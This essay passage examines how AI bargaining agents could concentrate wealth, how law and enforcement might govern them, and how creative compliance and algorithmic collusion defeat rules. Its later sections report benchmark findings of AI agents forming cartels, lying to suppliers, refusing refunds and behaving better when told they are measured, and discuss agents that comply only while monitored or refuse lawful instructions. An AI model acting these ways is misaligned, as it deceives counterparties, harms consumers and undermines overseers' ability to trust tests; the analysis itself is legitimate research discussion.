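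Another approach is to tilt trades toward the poorer party, as the bargaining clause in a model specification would. Kohlrausch and Gonçalves (2026), in *Does a rising tide lift all boats?*, simulate this in an economy of 1,000 people whose wealth also grows at random. With a weak tilt, a poor trader facing a very rich one wins about 51 percent of the time, and in one run only about 1 percent of people ended up with appreciable wealth. With a tilt ten times as strong, the poor trader wins about 60 percent of the time, and roughly a third of people kept more than a hundredth of the average wealth. They find that growth benefits the poorest only when the tilt is strong.

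That finding concerns shares of total wealth, since the simulation rescales everyone's wealth after each round. A person with a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy might still be better off than before. The growth also reaches each person independently of trading, so the study still leaves out gains from trade. It does suggest that a developer would not achieve much just by asking agents to go slightly easy on poorer parties.

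### What speed changes

According to Boghosian and colleagues, the long-run distribution of wealth in the taxed model depends on how much is redistributed per transaction. The yearly amount matters only insofar as it changes the amount per transaction. If people trade twice as often and the yearly tax stays the same, the tax is half as effective at limiting the concentration of wealth.

The tenant's hundred trades take almost two years at one a week, but an hour and forty minutes at one a minute, which is easy for an AI agent. Suppose a wealth tax of 5 percent a year, or about 0.1 percent per trade, is enough to keep wealth dispersed when people trade weekly. If they traded every minute, the state would have to collect about 0.1 percent of everyone's wealth every minute to have the same effect.

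Governments collect real taxes yearly, and would collect Rawls's inheritance tax once a generation. A legislature usually takes longer to change a tax than people take to make any of these trades. *Nonlinear redistribution of wealth from a stochastic approach* (2020) models a tax that the state collects at fixed intervals while yard-sale trading continues. A large enough payment at the end of the year could restore the tenant's savings, but she might have lost an apartment in March because she couldn't pay the deposit.

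In the model, more frequent trading does harm only if it increases the total amount people stake over the year. If agents divide the same spending into smaller bargains, the harm shrinks. A single trade with a 20 percent stake typically costs the poorer party about 2 percent of her wealth, while ten trades with 2 percent stakes typically cost her about 0.2 percent in all.

Stakes that are harmless when trades are rare could matter if agents bargain over the same things much more often, for example by renegotiating insurance or electricity prices every hour. With stakes of 2 percent, it takes about 10,200 trades to leave the typical tenant with 13 percent of her wealth. That would take 196 years at one trade a week, so she could safely ignore the problem, but only a week at one trade a minute. No household trades that often today, and the gains from trade would offset some or all of the loss.

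### Who has the better agents

So far the coin has been either fair or biased by assumption. In practice, differences between AI agents could bias it. In Project Deal, people with the stronger AI model got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. If richer people generally have stronger agents, this edge would work like the wealth advantage in Boghosian's model.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which access to agents can be unequal. The first is availability, or whether someone has a working agent. Access to a chatbot isn't enough, because an agent also needs software that lets it act. The second is quality, which includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to tools and databases, and temperament. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. The third is quantity. A property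 firm might run a thousand agents to test prices across a city, while a tenant runs one.

These inequalities can compound, and even people with equally capable agents might get unequal results, because some give better instructions. Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technologies partly because they act on people's behalf and compete directly with one another. A tenant with a weak agent may lose money to someone with a stronger one without realizing it, whereas a slow computer would still let the tenant read the lease.

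The article offers little evidence about who has agents now. It cites web traffic from August 2025, when ChatGPT's site ranked fourth among websites in India and had about 36 million visits from Nigeria. The figures suggest that people outside rich countries will use AI widely when it is cheap and works in ordinary language. But they measure visits to a chatbot, not how many people have capable agents, and they don't show whether the visitors were rich or poor. Sharp and colleagues describe technologies such as automated negotiation as "novel and largely unmeasured".

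Furendal (2024) reports in *Collective ownership of AI* that companies released 108 AI models in 2023, while academic institutions released 28. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling if private control concentrates economic and political power enough to threaten the institutions that promote justice. The erosion of fair background conditions would then be harder to undo, because it would also damage the taxes and regulators meant to correct it.

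### Whether cheap agents would help weaker parties

The hopeful reply is that a cheap agent helps people most when they had no help before. The landlord's firm already employs people who know the market, while a tenant with a free agent gets similar help for the first time. Sharp and colleagues note that consumers' agents could compare prices, negotiate and detect deceptive offers on a massive scale. If the benefits of extra quality level off, a "good enough" agent might do nearly as well as an expensive one.

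Equal agents would remove the bias from the coin, which is worth doing, but wealth concentrates in the yard-sale model even when the coin is fair. Cheap agents could help more by reducing mistakes about prices, which would lower the amount at stake in each trade. If stakes fell from 20 percent to 10 percent, the typical tenant would keep 61 percent of her wealth after a hundred trades instead of 13 percent. But four times as many trades would cancel nearly all of that benefit. Whether cheap agents protect poorer people therefore depends on whether they improve prices faster than they increase the number of trades.

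A city could test part of this by giving free agents to a random half of the tenants who apply for rent aid, then comparing what the two groups pay and save over several years. If the first group paid lower rents, even to landlords with the most expensive agents, that would support the hopeful reply. If the difference disappeared whenever landlords switched to better agents, the quality of agents would matter more than access to them. Researchers would also need records, by income, of which agents people use, how often those agents renegotiate a price and how much each bargain is worth to both sides. They should also follow tenants outside the experiment, because a landlord who loses $50 a month to a tenant with a good agent may try to recover it from a tenant who has none.

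## Whether law can keep up with AI agents

Many bargains that are each fair can together make background conditions unfair, and Rawls relied on government to correct this. Government may fail because the rule a tenant needs doesn't exist yet, or because landlords break it with little fear of getting caught. Passing a law solves only the first problem, since a landlord who ignores one cap on deposits will probably ignore a stricter one too.

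### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the first comprehensive law on AI, according to the European Commission's overview of its rules, *AI Act*. The Commission proposed it in 2021. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025, according to *Governing AI Agents* by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026). The Act will not take full effect until August 2028, partly because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

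| Start date | Rules | Postponed? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including harmful manipulation | No |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | No |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | No |
| December 2, 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | No, the Omnibus added it |
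| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit | Yes, by 16 months |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Yes, by a year |

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards, which turn the Act's requirements into instructions that engineers can follow, were late. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Writing the standards has already taken longer than passing the Act, which took about three years.

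Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, the delay at least spares companies some bad rules for a while, though it doesn't improve those rules.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems by what people use them for, and agents have no category of their own. An agent that bargains over an ordinary lease is probably not high-risk. The same agent would be high-risk if the landlord's firm used it to score tenants' credit or choose a caretaker from job applicants. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a firm that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use also takes on the developer's duties. Most of those duties don't start until December 2027.

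Third parties already have some protection. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills confirms that the Omnibus did not change the disclosure duty, so a tenant in Paris who writes to a landlord's agent should be told that it is an AI. The duty does not require anyone to tell her how hard the landlord instructed it to bargain. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities might cover an agent that takes advantage of a desperate tenant, but only in serious cases, and no rule in the Act addresses whether the rent is fair.

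Suing will be harder than the Commission once intended. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove what caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must implement by December 9, 2026, covers software. It lets people claim compensation for injuries and damaged property, so it won't help a tenant who overpaid.

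### Drafts in Congress and laws in the states

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it in September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). One bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group objected that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would impose a duty of care on AI companies,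 override state AI laws and, as the title suggests, let the federal government block unsafe models.

These drafts mainly concern developers and their most dangerous models, and a landlord's agent that extracts as much as it can from a tenant does not count as a catastrophe under them. A duty of care could help the tenant if Congress extended it to people who aren't the developer's customers. States have been quicker to deal with harms like hers. California's and New York's 2025 laws on rent-setting software govern how landlords use a product, so the House draft might leave them in place, though an override of all state AI laws might not.

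Rules written specifically for agents are rarer still. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of the field, Raji and Bashir (2026) found only one formal government framework. Singapore released it in January 2026, and its recommendations are voluntary.

### What older law already supplies

Much of the law that protects the tenant applies no matter who or what negotiates, which makes the shortage of new statutes less serious. A false claim about a rival applicant can be fraud whether a clerk or an agent makes it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a binding contract even if no person reviews the terms. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy didn't allow, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

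The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, covers much of what can go wrong between an agent and its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells her agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one if he reasonably thinks the job needs it, because he has implied authority to fill in details she left out. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may owe her the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own, so someone else has to bear that loss.

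Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty. Suppose a shopping agent finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach that duty, and the buyer might never learn of the cheaper offer. The law also encourages agents to disclose whom they represent, so that third parties can decide whether to deal with the principal and know whom to hold responsible. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected both duties.

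Older law leaves a larger gap when an AI agent replaces a public official. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person", the agent deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune.

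### When a fine stops deterring

A clear law still needs enforcement. Suppose a landlord gains $100 by illegally keeping part of a deposit, and the fine is $10,000. If the chance of getting caught is 1 percent, the expected fine is

$10,000 × 0.01 = $100,

which just offsets the gain. A landlord who cared only about money would have no reason to break the rule, though no reason to obey it either.

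Suppose the city's investigators prove 100 such cases a year, no matter how many violations occur. If agents make violations a hundred times as common, because they handle more leases or find more excuses to keep a deposit, the chance of detection falls to 0.01 percent and the expected fine falls to $1.

| Violations a year | Chance of detection | Expected fine for each violation | Total gained by violators | Total fines |
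|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | $200 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 10,000 | 1% | $100 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | $1 | $100 million | $1 million |

Below 10,000 violations, breaking the rule doesn't pay, which helps keep the number low. Above 10,000, each new violation makes the others a little safer, so a temporary surge could become permanent. In principle, the city could restore deterrence by raising the fine to $1 million. But few landlords could pay that, and few judges would order it over a $100 deduction.

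Regulators were stretched before AI agents became common. The US Federal Trade Commission, which handles antitrust as well as consumer fraud, counted about 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024 and had about 1,300 employees, or one for every 2,000 reports. This ratio doesn't measure how much fraud the agency detects, because a report doesn't prove a violation and one case can cover thousands of victims.

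A lawsuit against an AI developer could affect even more people, because a company that loses one case might change its product for all its users. But such lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a tenant who lost an apartment gains little from a judgment years later.

### Kolt's argument

A fine also works only if whoever breaks the rule can be made to care about it. Kolt argues that the three usual ways of controlling human agents all weaken when the agent is an AI system.

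The first is incentives. A firm can give its letting agent a commission for honest work or threaten to dismiss her for lying, but an AI agent doesn't by default want money or fear losing its job. Developers might train it to care about its own resources, but then it would have interests that compete with its principal's, which is the problem agency law was meant to solve. Incentives are also meant to deter disloyalty, which is often why human agents do harm, but an AI agent may do harm because it lacks the ability to do the task well.

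Monitoring is difficult because agents work faster than people can follow, and in tasks such as running an online shop it may be unclear what a good decision would have been. Kolt cites other legal scholars who find it odd to rely on people to check systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they might make similar mistakes, which people who trusted them would be less likely to notice. Enforcement is also difficult, because the threat of prison or public disgrace does not deter most software, and a company that depends on an agent may be reluctant to shut it down.

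Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that this treats software too much like a person. They would use agency law to identify harms and engineering to prevent them. Agents usually act through interfaces that other companies control, and an interface can reject a request. If the tenant sets a $2,000 payment limit at her bank, her agent can't pay a $3,000 deposit from the account, even if it has no motive to obey her.

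The reply works well against agents that exceed their authority but less well against deceit, because an interface that carries messages between two agents cannot verify that the rival applicant exists. Kolt is right that punishing the agent is pointless, but principals and developers still care about money, and they can change how the agent behaves. It is harder to say whether investigators can trace a violation back to them.

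### Records, liability and regulators' own agents

Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and to settle who is liable for it. This could include a lasting record of what each agent did and an identifier that links the agent to the model it runs on and to someone responsible for its conduct.

Records could restore much of the deterrence that the city lost. Suppose one property firm's agent commits 10,000 of the million violations. Each has only a 0.01 percent chance of detection, but the chance that investigators prove at least one is

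1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the city can fine the firm only for violations it finds separately, the firm can expect to pay for about one, or $10,000, against a gain of $1 million. But if finding one violation lets the city open the agent's records and find all the others, a fine of about $160 for each would cancel the gain on average. The city could then deter the firm with a much lower fine per violation.

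The firm would have an obvious reason to delete those records, so someone else, perhaps the rental site, should keep a copy. That creates a privacy problem, since the records would show what each tenant earns and how badly she needed a home. Identifiers also have to stay attached to tasks that are passed on. As Kolt points out, an agent may delegate tasks to other agents, and stopping the first one might leave the rest running.

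Records are less useful against ten thousand landlords who each break the rule once. But if they all use the same model, investigators could use identifiers to spot the pattern and trace it to the developer. This suggests a rough way to divide liability. The principal should be liable for instructions, such as an order to invent a rival applicant, and the developer should be liable when its model invents applicants unprompted, because landlords can't retrain the model.

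The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that participants at the Cambridge workshop disagreed about how much liability can achieve. Some thought private firms would have adequate incentives if the law treated them like employers, who are liable for what their staff do at work. Others pointed out that insurers will often pay the damages. Liability then makes firms more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it, and insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have improved security much.

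Regulators could use agents too. If AI let the city's investigators prove 10,000 cases a year instead of 100, the chance of detection would return to 1 percent, but the courts would then have to hear 10,000 cases. O'Keefe and colleagues think governments may have to use AI to oversee AI, because unassisted people won't be able to judge what advanced systems are doing. The public may object, since people often resent complete enforcement even of laws they support. The workshop's report cites a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it had issued millions in fines.

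### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose preventing violations instead of punishing them. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The landlord's agent could still push for $1,950, but it would not invent an applicant or demand a deposit above the cap.

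They present this as a complement to liability and make their strongest claims about government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. An AI warden that refused to forge the note would protect the prisoner better than a lawsuit filed after he had lost his sight. They are unsure when the law should require such agents in private business.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent should follow the law rather than its developer's idea of good conduct, because AI developers are a very small group, while in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. This fits the division of moral labor well, since public institutions would set the limits and agents would be partial within them.

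Such agents would also reduce the enforcement needed. If agents refused to commit 99 percent of the million violations, 10,000 would remain, and the original number of investigators could again catch 1 percent of them. If agents refused only 90 percent, 100,000 would remain and the expected fine would be only $10. Tenants would suffer far fewer violations, but a landlord whose agent was willing to break the law would still profit. Landlords who want to break the law are also the most likely to look for an agent that will.

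The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably obey any particular set of constraints, including the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. Reading statutes is no longer the main difficulty, since OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that an agent might comply only while it believes someone is monitoring it. Such an agent would pass the regulator's tests and break the law afterward. A government that had cut its investigators because it trusted those tests would be worse off than one that had never relied on law-following agents.

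Even agents that reliably obey the law could do harm. Legislatures pass some rules without expecting anyone to apply them every time. Suppose an old ordinance requires a permit to take in a lodger, and no official has asked to see one for decades. If a tenant who needs the extra income has no permit, her agent might refuse to advertise the room. The workshop's report concludes that, for many laws, agents should probably not obey perfectly.

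Someone also has to decide how an agent reads an unclear law. It could follow the text or the purpose, and where a rule divides money between consumers and companies, the choice could favor either side. If developers make that decision, they regain some of the power that the proposal was meant to take from them. An agent might also learn to discriminate. The workshop's report gives the example of a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime, so it refuses a man a request that it would grant a woman. A legal requirement to build law-following agents could also favor large developers, who can more easily afford to prove that they comply.

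These objections count against requiring every agent to obey every law, but they are much weaker against requiring agents to obey a short list of clear and serious prohibitions. An agent doesn't need a theory of interpretation to know that it may not forge a medical note. A deposit cap is nearly as clear, and a tenant who can't afford to sue would benefit if the landlord's agent respected it without a court order. When a rule is unclear, the agent could tell its principal so and leave the decision, and responsibility for it, to her.

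*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes obedience to law as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, and raises the question of whether AI systems should give effect to unjust laws. If a housing code is outdated, agents that follow it in every lease will still leave tenants exposed to whatever it fails to forbid.

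## Obeying the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose

Even an agent that never breaks a law can help its principal get around one. Suppose a city caps deposits at one month's rent so that poor tenants can afford to move. For a $1,900 apartment, the landlord's agent asks for a $1,900 deposit and a $1,900 "key service fee". The ordinance covers deposits but not fees. The tenant still has to find $3,800 before she gets the keys, just as she would have before the city acted.

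In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet (2001) describes "creative compliance", in which people keep to the wording of a law while undermining the policy behind it. Her account draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on research with Christopher Whelan into company accounts.

A landlord who takes a $3,800 deposit and hides it from the city simply breaks the rule. The landlord who charges the key fee gets the same money but can argue that the fee is legal, and often nobody contests the argument. If a court rejects it, he will probably have to return the fee, but few people will call him a fraud.

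Creative compliance is harder to separate from ordinary planning. Cornut St-Pierre (2019), in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, cites a definition of tax planning as arranging one's affairs to owe less tax, which would cover both, and notes that people disagree about where planning ends and abuse begins. One rough test is whether legislators wanted people to respond as they did. Legislators offer tax relief on pensions to encourage people to save in them, but no city council caps deposits to encourage landlords to charge key fees.

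### The orphan subsidiary

In the 1980s, well-known British companies used "orphan subsidiaries" to keep debts and losses out of their accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' results in its own. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. McBarnet describes a simple way around both tests.

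1. A sets up B with two types of shares, half of them ordinary and half preference.
2. A takes the ordinary shares and its bank takes the preference shares, so A doesn't own more than half.
3. A and the bank each appoint half the directors, so A doesn't control who sits on the board.
4. Each of A's directors gets two votes, and each of the bank's directors gets one.

If each side has three directors, A wins any contested vote by six to three. A can then borrow heavily through B without the debt appearing in the accounts that A's shareholders see.

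Parliament responded in 1989 with a broader definition, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies then formed 50-50 joint ventures and claimed that neither partner exercised control. Financial firms also avoided national insurance, a payroll tax, by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognized exchange, some firms paid bonuses in fine wine instead.

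### What this does to the division of moral labor

The landlord who charges the key fee has met his obligations under the division of moral labor. He obeyed the rules and favored himself, as he may. But the rules no longer produce the result that was supposed to make his partiality acceptable. If people may do anything the rules permit, legislators have to anticipate every evasion or close loopholes faster than people find them.

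Suppose the city needs 18 months to close a gap. If landlords' lawyers then take three years to find another, the cap works two-thirds of the time. If AI agents take a week, it works for about one week in 79.

McBarnet notes that creative compliance takes money or know-how. Cheap agents could supply the know-how to everyone, so a retired couple could avoid tax as skillfully as a property firm. That would be fairer to the couple but worse for anyone who depends on the tax revenue.

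### Whether anyone can design perfect rules

In *Where the Action Is*, G. A. Cohen imagines "a set of coercive rules so finely tuned" that even if everyone chose selfishly within them, the worst-off would do as well as under any other pattern of choices. Justice would then need no ethos beyond a willingness to obey the rules. Cohen dismisses the idea in a sentence, citing the economics literature on incentive compatibility as evidence that nobody can design such rules.

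A rule is incentive-compatible if people serve the designer's aim by pursuing their own. For example, suppose several tenants submit sealed bids for an apartment, and the highest bidder gets it at the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that each bidder then does best by bidding exactly what the apartment is worth to them. If a tenant would pay up to $1,950 and her closest rival bids $1,900, she pays $1,900 with any winning bid, so she gains nothing by bidding less than $1,950.

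A finely tuned rule could even handle the surgeon who would work three days instead of five at a 60 percent tax rate. The state could charge her a fixed $180,000, however much she works. Three days' work would leave her with nothing, so she works all five and keeps $120,000, and each cleaner has $65,000. Cohen wanted an ethos to bring about this result, but under this rule the surgeon produces it out of self-interest.

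But the state has to know that she could earn $300,000. The same bill would leave a surgeon who can earn only $200,000 with $20,000. If the tax office asks surgeons what they could earn, selfish ones will understate it. James Mirrlees made this problem central to the theory of income tax in 1971. Governments can observe income but not ability, so they tax income, and people can respond by working less. Rawls also objected that taxes on natural ability would force talented people into well-paid work.

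Bargains like the lease can fail too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if only the buyer knows the most they would pay, only the seller knows the least they would accept, and the likely ranges of those prices overlap, no voluntary procedure without outside subsidy can guarantee a deal whenever both would gain.

Cohen is therefore right that perfect rules are out of reach in realistic conditions. But these results depend on particular assumptions about what people know and may refuse, and they don't exclude rules that come close. If a rule got the cleaners to $64,000, the ethos could add only $1,000 more.

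Creative compliance supports Cohen's position better than the argument he used. The economists' proofs assume that the designer has listed every move people can make. Vickrey's auction works when bidders act separately, but if the other bidders all agree to bid no more than $1,500, the winner saves $400 a month and can share the savings with them.

### High prices without an agreement

An agreement like that is illegal, but sellers can sometimes get the same result without one. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (Michelson, 2023) explains that American antitrust law lets neighboring gas stations follow each other's price increases but forbids them to agree on one. Legislators wrote that rule for people, who usually have to talk before they can coordinate.

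By 2020, economists had shown in simulations that simple pricing programs that learned only from their own past profits could reach prices above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews this work along with evidence from real markets. In German towns with two competing gas stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests the programs raised margins by responding to each other, since software that was merely better at pricing should have helped a lone adopter too.

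Language models can also coordinate without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided up markets this way, each specializing in some of the products. It also cites newer work in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping agents. The tenant or driver who overpays may have no one to sue if nobody made an agreement.

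This coordination can be fragile. Suppose two sellers each make $100 a week while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other makes $200 for one week and nothing afterward, because its rival retaliates. If it values a dollar next week at *d* dollars today, keeping its price high is worth

$100 ÷ (1 − *d*).

When *d* is 0.9, that comes to $1,000 and undercutting doesn't pay. When *d* is 0.4, it is about $167, so the seller undercuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model of this kind to argue that differences in patience undermine collusion, since the less patient agent has more reason to undercut. Experiments in which every seller runs the same program may therefore exaggerate the danger of collusion in markets with varied agents. A rental market would lose that protection if the landlords all bought their agent from one company.

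### Models that look for loopholes

Agents can search hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law for loopholes. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested the most advanced language models of the time on American tax-minimization strategies. The models had to check whether a strategy worked, fill in the missing steps of a partial one, and devise strategies from scratch. One model produced an apparently new strategy.

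*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that searches a formal version of the law for ways to pay less tax. The bottleneck was turning statutes into code, which even the larger language models did not do well enough. Both projects used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results probably understate what current models can find.

A legislature can run the same search on a bill before passing it, and the prototype's developers hope public institutions will do so. The legislature can then close a gap before anyone has a financial stake in it. But legislators have to find every important gap and agree to close it, because a single remaining gap is enough for a taxpayer.

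### Agents told only to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studies what they do when profit is the only goal. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. The company tells the model that it will be judged solely on its final bank balance. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at one location.

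Collusion has varied from one Claude model to the next. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that price-fixing became less frequent with that model, while *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a relapse in June. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. According to a TechCrunch story that Reece (2026) recounts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then undercut them by charging $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also broke cooperative agreements with rival agents, made up supplier bids, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

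Andon Labs found in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that, by September, several newer models had stopped forming cartels but still acted deceptively. The balances below are averages from runs without competitors, and the last column covers both versions of the test.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude; lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
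| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Did not collude; lied to suppliers and rivals and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Did not collude; lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it also lied to a new supplier, saying its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it actually had. Training against one kind of misconduct evidently did not remove the other. The most profitable model in the table never lied, so high profits didn't require dishonesty.

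Price-fixing and lying to suppliers are ordinary rule-breaking, but the models' reasoning sometimes comes closer to creative compliance. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

Losing money may make agents less scrupulous. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Agents under pressure to recover losses often chose harmful ways to do so, such as dealings on the dark web.

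Simulations are becoming harder to interpret because models recognize them. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the vending test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut the task's designers didn't intend. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task measured agents' behavior. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57 percent of runs without that mention and 53 percent with it. So a newer model may respect the purpose of a task mainly when it expects someone to check.

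### Broad standards and anti-avoidance rules

The city could replace its deposit cap with a standard, such as a ban on unreasonable charges before a tenant moves in. That would cover key fees and any similar fees landlords introduce later. British accounting regulators did something similar when they required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form. Their standard took nine years and four drafts because critics called it vague and impractical. Companies then asked for guidance, and some treated the regulators' examples as new rules to work around. By 2001, the enforcement panel had used the standard only once, against a small company.

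Standards can also reward paperwork. American law often reduces a firm's liability if the firm can show that it has an "effective" internal compliance program, but Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* finds little evidence that such programs deter misconduct. A developer with a legal duty to take "effective" steps against avoidance might write an impressive manual without changing its agent.

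General anti-avoidance rules let officials or courts cancel the tax benefit of a scheme that complies with every specific rule. British judges took a step in this direction in the *Ramsay* case, which concerned a circle of loans and sales designed to create an artificial tax loss. They considered the transactions together and observed that they had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Advisers responded by giving later schemes a business purpose, recording it in the minutes and spreading the steps over a longer period.

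Agents might make that tactic harder. A landlord's instruction to "get around the deposit cap", or an agent's own reasoning about plausible deniability, would be good evidence of what a fee was for if a record of it were kept.

Lawyers and accountants object that such powers leave people unsure what the law is, penalize them retroactively and give officials too much discretion. McBarnet takes the uncertainty seriously, but points out that governments resorted to these powers because people abused specific rules. Britain tried to limit the problem in 2013 with a statutory rule that applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. A city could show similar restraint by canceling the key fee without fining the landlord, since no ordinance had warned him. He would lose only money that the cap was meant to let the tenant keep.

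### Agents that follow a rule's purpose

McBarnet concludes that new laws alone won't end creative compliance, because people who treat law as "a material to be worked on" will work on the new laws too unless their attitude changes. Tax offices have tried to change that attitude among taxpayers and advisers by presenting paying tax as a mark of good citizenship. A developer could try to train a model to respect the law's purpose. Such a model would refuse to charge an illegal deposit, as any law-following agent would, but it would also refuse to invent a key fee to replace the deposit.

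Such an agent first has to know the rule's purpose, and people may disagree about it. If the council capped deposits to help poor tenants move, the key fee defeats the cap. If it wanted to stop landlords from inventing damage and keeping the money, an openly nonrefundable fee arguably doesn't defeat it. Council members may have voted for the cap for both reasons.

People can also appeal to a rule's purpose to excuse breaking it. *Creative Non-compliance* (2021) draws on interviews and focus groups held during Britain's first Covid lockdown, in which people justified breaking restrictions by claiming that they had kept to the spirit of the law. An agent could do the same, as Fable 5 nearly did with "market stabilization". A developer can prevent this by letting a rule's purpose forbid more than its text does, but never permit what the text forbids.

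An agent that second-guesses lawful instructions is also less predictable, because a landlord can't tell in advance what it will refuse, and two models may interpret the same ordinance differently. It also takes power from its principal and gives it to the developer, whom nobody elected to interpret the housing code. Tenants could lose too. Suppose a tenant would lose $300 a month in rent aid if she earned $100 more, and asks her agent to turn down an extra shift. If the agent refused because it decided the council wanted her to work more, she could end up $200 a month worse off.

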